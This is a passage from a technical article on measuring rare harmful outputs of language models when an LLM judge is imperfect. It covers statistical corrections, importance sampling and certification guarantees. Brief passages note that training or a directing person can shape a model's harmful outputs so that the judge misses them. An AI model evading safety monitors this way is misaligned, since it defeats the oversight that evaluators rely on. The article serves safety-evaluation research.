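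Their strongest results come from events with an unusually good surrogate. In their Token Presence tests, the surrogate was the average log-probability of the chosen token. They report an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times over plain sampling for such events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, after accounting for training the proposal. A surrogate for "gives usable help with a crime" would be much less direct, and they leave such events to future work.

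In the running example, suppose the evaluator finds a broader guide, perhaps one that rewards any departure from the usual refusals. The new proposal puts probability 0.1 on each of the three rare kinds of response and 0.7 on the rest. With 500 human-labelled samples, the estimate now centres on the true value of 10⁻⁵ with a typical error of about 11%. More samples could also have fixed the problem with the earlier guide, but it needed about 64,000 labels for similar precision.

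If the original judge labels the same 500 samples, the typical error is also about 11%, but the estimate centres on 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Neither a better guide nor more samples will move it to the true value.

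## Correcting an estimate with human labels

To move an estimate from p towards π, an evaluator needs people to label some of the outputs. The standard statistical corrections need only a few hundred labels when the event is common, but millions when it happens once in 100,000 responses. Labelling only the flagged outputs reduces the number to a few hundred, but the evaluator must then search separately for the harmful responses that the judge missed.

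### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The standard correction comes from medical screening. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. The derivation starts from the base-rate formula used earlier:

p = sπ + f(1 − π)

Moving f to the left gives p − f = (s − f)π, so

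π = (p − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists usually write this in terms of specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, which is 1 − f:

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtracting f removes the false positives, and dividing by s − f corrects for the misses. In the running example, s is 0.2 and f is about 10⁻⁵, so the formula gives (1.2 × 10⁻⁵ − 1.0 × 10⁻⁵) / 0.2 = 10⁻⁵, the correct rate.

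The evaluator has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, which contains outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. The denominator, known as Youden's index, measures how much better the judge is than chance. If the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, the index is zero and the formula is undefined. If the index is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

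In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied the estimator to LLM judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels. The corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever its value. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few values. They also had GPT-4.1-mini predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred on the website Chatbot Arena. The correction reduced the bias for all six models tested, though the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

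### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer correction that doesn't require separate estimates of s and f. The evaluator measures the judge's rate on a large unlabelled set, then subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

estimate = judge's rate − average of (judge's label − human label)

Each label is 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The model's label minus the human label is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a miss and 0 when the two agree, so on average the difference equals a − m. The method therefore estimates π = p − a + m directly.

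A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator choose how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate in the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the calibration set)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the estimate the lowest variance.

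Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for large samples prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, too wide to exclude most possible rates.

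The true rates in these simulations ran from 10% to 90%, so the advantage of PPI++ may not carry over to rare events.

### What happens when the event is rare

Suppose the evaluator in the running example takes the judge's error rates from a benchmark, where s = 0.9 and f = 0.01. Rogan–Gladen then gives

(0.000012 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) ≈ −0.011

As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the corrected estimate is negative whenever the apparent rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. Since a probability can't be negative, the usual remedy is to replace it with zero. But if the assumed false-positive rate is 1%, the evaluator would then report zero for every model that the judge flags less than 1% of the time, however much those models differed.

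Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had a milder version of this problem when they used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms of a scientific paper made the same point. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, it recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. Their correction therefore subtracts this false-positive rate, 0.032, from the apparent rate and gives zero for anything lower. For criticisms by two different human reviewers, it reduced the rate of matches from about 6% to 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7.7%. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so 94 negative examples are barely enough to correct an apparent rate of 6%, and these data can't rule out that every apparent match was false.

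Uncertainty about f shrinks slowly as the calibration set grows. If the judge makes no errors on n harmless outputs, the 95% upper limit on f is about 3/n. Showing that f is below 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million labelled outputs with no errors, which would cost about $5.5 million at the $1.84 per response quoted earlier. The judge in the running example makes errors, and f is nearly as large as p, so the estimate of π depends on the small difference between them. Estimating π to within 10% would require knowing f to within 2 × 10⁻⁷, which takes about 250 million labels.

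An error in the sensitivity also makes the estimate wrong. With the correct f but the benchmark's s = 0.9, the formula gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true value.

Sometimes the evaluator can get negative examples without human labeling. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimated how many scientific papers LLMs had written. It measured a detector's false-positive rate on papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and assumed that the detector missed nothing. An evaluator of harmful outputs could use a model's answers to ordinary questions, nearly all of which are harmless. But those answers might not include any of the garbled text that causes the false positives in the running example. Assuming no misses would also leave most of the harm out of the estimate.

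Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem either. If people label 10,000 random responses from the running example's model, there is about an 84% chance that the judge agrees with all their labels. The correction is then zero, and the calibration data don't show that it is uncertain. One false positive among these responses would lower the estimate by 10⁻⁴, making it negative, and one miss would raise it to about eleven times π.

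To estimate π with a typical error of 10%, an evaluator would need about 18 million labels with ordinary prediction-powered inference, 10 million by labelling random responses and ignoring the judge, and about 9.7 million with PPI++. For a rare event, the share of labels PPI++ saves compared with ignoring the judge is roughly the judge's precision times its sensitivity, which here is 1/6 × 1/5, or about 3%. Even if precision and sensitivity were both 90%, the evaluator would still need about 1.9 million labels with PPI++.

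Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen beats labeling the same number of random outputs without a judge. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, their condition holds only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. With 99% for both, the range widens to about 1% to 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition at all, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, which they present as an easier task.

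### Reusing error rates from another model

If a judge's error rates were the same for every model, an evaluator could pay for one very large calibration set and reuse it. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen partly because it allows this. The method requires only that the judge's error rates on correct answers and on incorrect answers stay the same across datasets. In their simulation, the share of correct answers differed between the calibration and test sets, but the judge's error rates did not. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference became biased.

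In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler tested whether error rates stay the same across models by having two LLM judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's index of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates gave an estimate 33 points lower than Qwen's, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points lower. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma as more accurate but gave a gap of about 15 points.

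Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's index between models before using the same error rates for each, but this check isn't always enough. On mathematics questions, the index of the judge, Mistral Large, differed between models by an amount small enough to be chance. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma about 9 points behind, when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

The calibration set for Kim and colleagues' correction contained no pairs of criticisms by two human reviewers. The researchers call the assumption that GPT-5.4's error rates also apply to such pairs "plausible but untested".

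The assumption is harder to defend for harmful outputs, because f depends on which harmless responses a model produces. If the developer in the running example fixed the garbled text, p would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and f to zero. An evaluator who kept the old f of 10⁻⁵ would get a negative estimate of π and report zero, although π would still be 10⁻⁵.

Precision measured on one model doesn't carry over to another either, since the same fix raises it from 1/6 to 1. Lee and colleagues point out that precision changes with the true rate even when the judge's error rates stay the same. An evaluator should therefore collect new labels for each target model, which is practical only if each model needs few labels.

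### Labelling the flagged outputs

Most of the labels in a random calibration set go to refusals that the judge handled correctly. These labels are wasted if the aim is to find false positives, because every false positive is among the flagged outputs. Let r be the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. Then

π = precision × p + r × (1 − p)

The first term is t and the second is m. Chen and colleagues use this split in their most efficient estimator, but they draw the calibration set at random. For a rare event, sampling the flagged and unflagged outputs separately requires far fewer human labels.

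In the running example, suppose people label 200 randomly chosen flagged outputs and find 33 harmful ones. Precision is then about one in six, and multiplying it by p gives t = 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 0.3 × 10⁻⁶. Estimating t as accurately from random outputs would take about 20 million labels. The same 200 labels also give the false-positive mass, a = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, with the same standard error.

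Collecting 200 flagged outputs by plain sampling would still take about 17 million responses. The judge must evaluate every response, but people read only the 200 it flags.

Human labels contain errors too. If the labellers were wrong on 5% of both the harmful and the harmless responses, they would call 20% of the flagged outputs harmful instead of 16.7%, and t would come out 20% too high. If the evaluator knows the labellers' error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 16.7%. The correction works well here because harmful responses aren't rare among flagged outputs.

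A study with many prompts must also account for how the auditors chose which outputs to label. Suppose the judge flags 10⁻⁴ of the responses to one prompt, with 10% precision, and 10⁻⁶ of the responses to another, with 90% precision. An audit that labels equal numbers of flagged responses from each prompt would find 50% precision overall. But the first prompt produces nearly all the flags, so the correct precision for estimating the average rate is about 11%, and using 50% would make t nearly five times too high. Auditors can correct for this by dividing each labelled output's contribution by the probability that it was chosen for labelling. Chen and colleagues propose a weight of this kind for judges whose error rates vary between items.

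### Flagged outputs from a proposal

In the worked example of importance sampling, 500 draws from the proposal contained about 200 flagged responses, of which 150 were garbled and 50 harmful. Counting these gives a precision of 25%, but only under the proposal. Multiplying p by 25% would give t = 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 50% too high.

Each garbled response has an importance weight of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ and each harmful one a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The precision under the target model is the harmful responses' share of the total weight:

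(50 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) / (50 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ + 150 × 3.3 × 10⁻⁵) = 1/6

Multiplying by p gives the correct t of 2 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 0.3 × 10⁻⁶. So 200 labels are about as informative here as with plain sampling, but the evaluator needs 500 responses from the proposal instead of 17 million from the target model.

If the budget covers labeling only some of the flagged responses, people could label all of the most heavily weighted ones and a random sample of the rest, again dividing each response's contribution by its chance of selection.

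### Searching the unflagged outputs

Auditing flagged outputs cannot help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in an AI ordering agent, but the automatic gate meant to stop faulty versions passed every conversation. With no flags and an estimated sensitivity of zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the defect rate.

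The same 3/n limit applies to a random sample of unflagged outputs. If people read 200 and find none harmful, the 95% upper limit on m is about 0.015, which is 1,500 times the true π. To bring the limit down to 10⁻⁶, they would have to read about three million without finding a harmful one. In the running example, they would find about 24 harmful outputs among those three million, because the missed mass is 8 × 10⁻⁶.

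The judge's scores may help the evaluator choose which responses to label. Suppose responses that fall just short of the cutoff have a total probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and contain three quarters of the missed mass. Then 30% of them are harmful. With 200 labels, the evaluator could estimate the missed mass among them as 6 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 0.6 × 10⁻⁶. Adding t would bring the total to 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is much closer to π than t alone.

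This works only for misses that the judge scored as borderline. A harmful response that the StrongREJECT judge misclassified as a refusal would score zero, the same score as millions of real refusals.

Signals that the decision rule does not use can also help reviewers find defects. In *Catching One in Five*, the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and did not use the LLM judge's opinion. In a set of 220 conversations that all passed, the judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, mostly in order confirmation and the contents of the cart. Reviewers would probably have found defects much faster by starting with those 125.

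Adding a second judge is another way to search for harmful outputs that the first one missed. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* discusses a similar situation in medicine, where doctors have two tests but confirm the disease only in people who test positive on at least one. If the tests miss cases independently, the overlap between the cases they detect gives an estimate of how many both missed.

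Suppose the running example's judge flags 200 harmful responses in 100 million, a second judge flags 300, and 60 responses are in both sets. The second judge has then flagged 30% of the first judge's 200. If it also flags 30% of all harmful responses, the total is 300/0.3 = 1,000, which matches the true number.

But similar judges tend to miss the same harmful responses. If both had flagged the same 150 harmful responses, the same calculation would give 400, and the evaluator would overlook most of the missed harm. The second judge must also have a low false-positive rate, since even a rate of one in 1,000 would leave people 100,000 harmless responses to read.

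The evaluator can also draw unflagged outputs from a proposal. With the broader proposal from the end of the previous section, 500 draws would contain about 400 unflagged outputs, 50 of them harmful. Labelling all 400 would give an estimate of m = 8 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need about seven million labels to reach the same standard error.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If every harmful response of the missed kind had a weight of at most W, finding none in n draws would put a 95% upper limit of about 3W/n on m. But the evaluator has no examples from which to learn W. In the earlier worked example, flagged harmful responses had weights of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Using that figure as W with 500 draws would give a limit of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, about 67 times lower than the true missed mass, because the missed kind actually had a weight of 0.008.

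Drawing half of the responses from the target model would guarantee that no weight exceeds 2. The limit would then be about 6/n, so showing that m is below 10⁻⁶ would take about six million draws. A proposal can therefore greatly reduce the number of draws needed to measure misses that it produces often, but proving that there are no others would still take many draws.

### The correction factor in structural engineering

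Structural engineers have a similar problem when they estimate how often a design will fail. Their trusted test is a slow computer simulation, so they often train a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict its results. In *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) say that it is almost impossible in practice to quantify the error from replacing the simulation with a surrogate. They instead use the surrogate to choose which cases to simulate, and the simulation to determine which of those cases fail.

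The same method works for harmful outputs if human labels take the place of the simulation. Let g(x) be a guide, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for responses more likely to be harmful. The intended probability is then a product:

π = G × c

The evaluator can estimate G, the average of g(x) over the target model's responses, without human labels. To estimate the correction factor c, the evaluator draws a second sample in which each response appears in proportion to M(x)g(x), its probability under the target model times its guide value. People label this sample, and c is the average over all its responses, with each harmful one counted as 1/g(x) and each harmless one as zero. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) notes that the correction factor is 1 if the surrogate is perfect.

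If the guide is the judge's verdict, G is p and c is precision, so their product is t. The method requires the guide to be above zero wherever the true event can occur. A yes-or-no verdict does not meet this requirement, because it is zero for every harmful response the judge misses.

The judge's score can make a better guide. The table uses the borderline responses from the previous example, with a guide value of 1 for flagged responses, 0.3 for borderline ones and 0 for the rest.

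| Kind of response | Probability | Guide value | Expected number in 300 draws | Harmful among them | Each harmful one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 200 | 33 | 1 |
| Borderline, not flagged | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Low score, not flagged | 0.99997 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Here G is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and c is about 0.44, so the estimate is 8 × 10⁻⁶. The remaining 2 × 10⁻⁶ lies in low-scoring responses, which the sample cannot include.

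Dubourg and colleagues avoid zeros by accounting for the surrogate's uncertainty. Their surrogate predicts whether a design will fail and how far the prediction might be wrong, and they use the resulting probability of failure as the guide. In one illustration, the surrogate's best prediction is that a safe design will fail, but the guide gives it only a 60% chance of failing. Where the surrogate has seen few examples, its uncertainty is usually large, so the guide still sends some samples there. By contrast, an LLM judge may give a very low score to an unfamiliar kind of harm, just as it does to an ordinary refusal.

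Giving the low-scoring responses a tiny guide value would satisfy the requirement but wouldn't help much. With a value of 10⁻⁵, over a third of the draws would be low-scoring responses, but only about one draw in 1.4 million would be a harmful low-scoring response, and each of these would count as 100,000 responses.

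## Guarantees stated in terms of a judge

A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need an exact value for π, only an assurance that π is below some tolerated level. Several methods now offer such assurances for language models, as proofs or confidence limits. When a judge defines the event, the argument for safety usually has this form:

1. The method proves that the judged probability p is at most some small number ε.
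2. The judge is a good approximation to what the evaluator means by harm.
3. Therefore harmful outputs are rare.

Both premises can be true, in the ordinary sense of "good approximation", while the conclusion is false.

### What a bound on the judged probability implies

The intended probability is π = t + m, and the true-positive mass t is part of p, so it can't exceed ε. What follows from the first premise is therefore

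π ≤ ε + m

The missed mass m equals (1 − s)π, where s is the judge's sensitivity. Substituting this and rearranging gives the same bound in another form:

π ≤ ε / s

Here s has to be the sensitivity on the target model's own harmful outputs, since those are the outputs that make up π.

The false-positive mass a appears in neither formula. False positives raise p, which makes p ≤ ε harder to prove, but they can't make the conclusion about harm false. Misses can make it false, because they lower p without lowering π.

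The second premise helps only if it limits m. Suppose the judge agrees with careful human readers on 99% of the target model's outputs. All its misses are among the other 1%, so m is at most 0.01 and π ≤ ε + 0.01. If ε is one in a million, allowing for these misses makes the bound on π about 10,000 times larger.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example takes a sensitivity of 0.95 from a benchmark and reports p/0.95 as an upper bound on π. The table shows this bound for three versions of the target model.

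| Target model | p | m | π | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Garbled text fixed | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nothing flagged any more | 0 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |

The original bound is correct only because the false positives happen to outweigh the misses. After the developer fixes the garbled text, the judge produces no false positives, but the reported bound is nearly five times too low. Using the true sensitivity of 0.2 would have given the correct bound of 10⁻⁵.

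In the last row, the developer has trained or filtered the model until the judge flags nothing. The model still gives harmful help eight times in a million. The judge is unchanged, but its sensitivity has fallen from 0.2 to zero because the developer removed exactly the harmful outputs it could recognise. The result would be worse if training instead taught the model to give the flagged kind of help in a form the judge misses. Then p would be zero and π would still be 10⁻⁵.

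### A test that allows for the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the second premise by measuring the judge's errors and accounting for them in the test. Their procedure certifies a model only if the data would be surprising if the model's failure rate were at or above the tolerated level ε. It aims to certify an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time.

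The evaluator takes these steps:

1. Have people label a small calibration set, run the judge on the same outputs, and estimate its sensitivity ŝ and false-positive rate f̂.
2. Calculate the judged rate that a model exactly at the tolerated level would have, ε′ = f̂ + (ŝ − f̂)ε. This is the base-rate formula with π set to ε.
3. Subtract a margin for uncertainty to get a cutoff.
4. Run the judge on N other outputs and certify the model if the share flagged is below the cutoff.

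If the calibration set contains n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless outputs, the cutoff is

ε′ − 1.645 × √[ ε′(1 − ε′)/N + ε²ŝ(1 − ŝ)/n₁ + (1 − ε)²f̂(1 − f̂)/n₀ ]

The three terms under the root account for random variation in the judged sample, in ŝ and in f̂. In one of the paper's simulated settings, ε is 0.25, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and there are 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If the calibration set contains 25 harmful outputs and gives the correct error rates, ε′ is 0.275 and the cutoff is about 0.238, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 21%. With the 100 human labels alone, the observed failure rate would have to be below about 18%, so the judge makes it easier to certify a good model.

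Feng, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrongful certification is at most 5% plus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀. They describe this as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the error, so it doesn't set a definite limit for a small calibration set.

Their experiments suggest that the extra error is small when failures are common. They ran 1,000 trials per setting. In simulations with sensitivity fixed at 0.95, wrongful certifications stayed within 5% even when the judge flagged half or more of the acceptable outputs, but a judge that bad gave no advantage over the human labels alone. Wrongful certifications also stayed at about 5% or below on real data, where the researchers tested how often two small models misclassified toxic comments and hateful tweets, and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers.

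The test often failed to certify acceptable models, and prediction-powered inference usually did better at certifying them. The researchers prefer their own method for certification because it shows how the judge's two error rates affect the result.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The guarantee covers failure as the human labellers define it, and Feng, Shen and colleagues warn that any bias in the labels passes into the certificate. The calibration outputs and the judged outputs must also be independent draws from the same distribution. This condition justifies using ŝ as the sensitivity on the target model's own failures.

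The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a small model misclassified 41% of tweets, and the tolerated rate was 30%. In the calibration set of 25 tweets, the judge flagged all eight of the model's errors but also nine of its 17 correct answers, so the estimated false-positive rate, f̂, was 53%. That estimate must have been too high, because the judge flagged only 44.7% of answers in the larger set, and a judge that does better than chance can't have a false-positive rate above its overall flag rate. The test therefore attributed too many flags to false positives. It wrongly certified the model because the 44.7% flag rate was below the resulting cutoff of about 46%. An evaluator who reused those 25 tweets to test ten similar models could wrongly certify all ten.

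The paper also considers letting evaluators use prior knowledge about the judge, for example that a GPT-4 judge usually has a sensitivity above 0.8 on similar tasks. Correct limits like this make it easier to certify good models, but the researchers acknowledge that if the limits are wrong, the test can certify bad models more than 5% of the time.

### When the tolerated rate is tiny

The lowest tolerated rate in the experiments on real data was 1%. At a tolerated rate of one in 100,000, uncertainty about the judge is much larger than the difference the test is meant to detect.

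Suppose the judge has a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.9, and people have labelled a calibration set of 1,000 harmless outputs. A model at the tolerated rate would have a judged rate only 0.000009 higher than a perfectly safe model's. The margin for uncertainty in the estimated false-positive rate, f̂, is about 0.005, nearly 600 times as large. The test can therefore certify the perfectly safe model only if the calibration set contains at least 17 false positives instead of the expected ten, which happens in about 3% of runs. Because certification depends mostly on chance variation in the calibration set, a model that gives harmful help once in 1,000 responses, 100 times the tolerated rate, would still pass in about 1% of runs. Certifying the safe model even half the time would take about 330 million harmless outputs with human labels.

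Feng, Shen and colleagues also work out when a judge is worth using at all. For large samples, their test certifies good models more often than human labels alone only if

(s − f)² > [ ε²s(1 − s)/π + (1 − ε)²f(1 − f)/(1 − π) ] / [ π(1 − π) ]

For a rare event and a model with half the tolerated rate of harm, this simplifies to requiring a sensitivity above 80% and, at a sensitivity of 95%, a false-positive rate below about 0.7π. A judge for one-in-a-million harm would therefore need to flag fewer than one in a million harmless outputs.

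Sensitivity causes a more dangerous problem. In the running example, a random calibration set of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones, which leaves ŝ undefined. An evaluator might then take ŝ = 0.95 from a benchmark. Suppose the garbled text has been fixed, the tolerated rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the judge is run on ten million responses. The cutoff is then about 36 flags. The judge will flag only about 20 responses, so the model will almost always pass, although its true harm rate is twice the tolerated rate. With the correct sensitivity of 0.2, a model exactly at the tolerated rate would get about ten flags, so the cutoff would be lower and this model would fail. The formula's margin doesn't prevent the error, because it covers chance variation in ŝ but not the use of the wrong outputs to measure it.

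The paper lists rare failures among its limitations because the normal approximation used for the cutoff becomes unreliable for them. It suggests exact binomial limits instead, which would fix that problem but wouldn't supply the missing harmful examples.

### A conformal guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled data to choose a cutoff that keeps some measure of loss below a target on new data, with few assumptions about the model. They often decide which outputs to keep using a score that takes little compute. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes this score as an imperfect proxy for the loss. The guarantee's meaning depends on whether a learned model supplies only the score or also the loss.

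Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a classifier to filter responses but measure harm by human ratings. For each prompt in a calibration set, they generate several responses and score them for toxicity with the classifier. For each possible cutoff, they keep the responses that score below it and record the worst human rating among them. They then choose the highest cutoff at which a cautious estimate of the tail risk still meets the target. One of their measures of tail risk is the average over the worst 10% of prompts.

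By their theorem, the chance that the human-rated tail risk meets the target becomes at least the chosen confidence level as the calibration set grows. The system uses the classifier to select which responses it may give, but the loss in the theorem is the human rating, so the bound holds however badly the classifier agrees with people. A poor classifier makes the system generate more responses before it finds an acceptable one, or decline to answer more often.

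In their experiments, however, Chen, Shen and colleagues used scores from Detoxify, a published toxicity classifier, in place of human ratings. For the automated score, they used copies of Detoxify retrained on biased data. They generated responses to 10,000 prompts with LLaMA 2 7B, chose the cutoffs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The measured tail risk stayed below the target even when the correlation between the two scores was only 0.57.

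This is a reasonable test of the mathematics, and the researchers call it semi-synthetic, but the quantity they control is Detoxify's score. If a company used Detoxify as the rater in a real deployment, the theorem would still hold, with "human rating" replaced by "Detoxify score". Toxic text that Detoxify rates as harmless would count as zero loss in both the calibration and the guarantee.

The targets are also far too loose for rare events. The strictest was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every rating were either 0 or 1, an average of 0.15 over the worst 10% of prompts would allow a fully toxic response to 1.5% of all prompts. The theorem covers only prompts from the same distribution as the calibration set.

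Some conformal guarantees avoid learned losses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses losses that a program can compute, such as whether an answer exactly matches the reference. The reference may still be wrong, but the loss doesn't depend on a classifier that could miss a mismatch.

### Certifying a model's answers to one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, criticise existing estimates, including those of Angell and colleagues, for lacking formal guarantees. They set out to bound the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. An "oracle", which can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, labels each output as harmful or harmless. Their bounds apply to the probability that the oracle labels an output harmful, so with a classifier they bound p.

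They get an upper limit by applying the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for a proportion, to ordinary samples. Their new contribution is a lower limit. They treat all possible answers as a tree branching at every token, and search the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. Whenever the oracle flags a partial answer, they add its probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the full probability, because it includes only part of the tree.

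With a learned oracle, the two limits fail in opposite ways. An upper limit on p can be too low for π because of misses. A lower limit L on p can be too high because of false positives, and implies only that

π ≥ L − a

In the running example, a proof that p is at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ would be correct, but π is only 10⁻⁵.

The proof of the lower limit also assumes that once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too. A list of forbidden words satisfies this assumption because later text can't remove a word, but many classifiers don't. A classifier might flag the opening of a scam email, then clear the whole answer when the model then explains how to recognise the scam. The running total would count that branch even though the classifier doesn't flag the finished answer. The evaluator could redefine the event as "the classifier flags the answer at any point", but a 128-token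 answer would then give the classifier up to 128 chances to make a false positive.

Three of the four experiments use word lists. For a request to Llama 3.2 3B about the ingredients of an explosive, the list contained the names of three acids. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, one setting gave a lower limit of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ and an upper limit of 0.052. These limits are correct for the word list, but they differ by a factor of about 120,000. In another experiment, about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one answer that was counted as harmful warned that this is illegal and then named a package for general network tasks. A stricter evaluator might not call that answer harmful, and its probability should then be left out of a lower limit on π.

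### Learned specifications

The same issue arises in proposals to prove the safety of AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out one such proposal with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

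If a neural network trained on human judgements supplies part of the specification, that network serves as the judge. A proof that the system's probability of entering a state the network rejects is at most ε gives π ≤ ε + m, where m is the probability of reaching a harmful state that the network accepts. The m term remains even if the proof is flawless and the world model is exact, because the verifier checks the system against the specification, not against the human judgements the network learned from.

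### Where blind spots come from

Some blind spots come from the labels or instructions that define the judge. In Feng, Shen and colleagues' test of Alpaca-7B, the judge's instructions list 19 categories of harm, from violence to animal abuse, and count any response outside them as safe. They also exempt responses that are only educational or explanatory. Both rules are sensible ways to prevent false positives, but a judge that follows them will miss any harm not on the list and may be too lenient on usable instructions presented as a lesson. A fine-tuned classifier has the same problem with harms that its training examples lack or mislabel.

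Other blind spots arise because the judge and the target model make the same mistakes. Some detectors read the target model's internal activations, and *Prefix Probing* (2025) points out that the model's understanding of safety limits how well these detectors perform. If the model doesn't recognise that a request is dangerous, it is less likely to refuse, and the detector is less likely to raise an alarm. A separate judge trained on similar data can have a similar weakness.

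Shared mistakes help explain why a judge's sensitivity can be much higher on a benchmark than on a well-trained model's own outputs. Suppose the judge catches 99% of obviously harmful outputs and 1% of subtly harmful ones. If 96% of the harmful outputs in a benchmark are obvious, the judge's sensitivity there is 95%. If safety training then makes obvious harm 100 times rarer in the target model but leaves subtle harm unchanged, only about 19% of the remaining harmful outputs are obvious, and the judge's sensitivity on them is 20%, as in the running example. The benchmark figure is then useless for bounding the remaining harm, even though training has made the model much safer.

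A model, or a person directing one, may also shape harmful outputs so that the judge doesn't flag them.

### Judges that deliberately overflag

Since false positives don't invalidate an upper bound, an evaluator can lower the judge's cutoff until it flags anything remotely suspicious. If the judge flagged every harmful output, m would be zero and π ≤ ε would hold without further assumptions.

In the running example, the borderline responses described earlier contain three quarters of the missed harm. Lowering the cutoff to include them raises p from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and reduces m from 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The resulting bound is about three times the true π, which may be tight enough for someone who only needs to know that harm is rarer than one in 10,000.

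The remaining misses have scores as low as ordinary refusals, so no useful cutoff will include them. If the developer trains the model until the stricter judge flags nothing, p will be zero but harm will remain at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Overflagging has reduced the unseen harm fourfold in this example, but the guarantee still depends on m, which has not been measured. The training may also make the model refuse many harmless requests.

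### Several unlike judges

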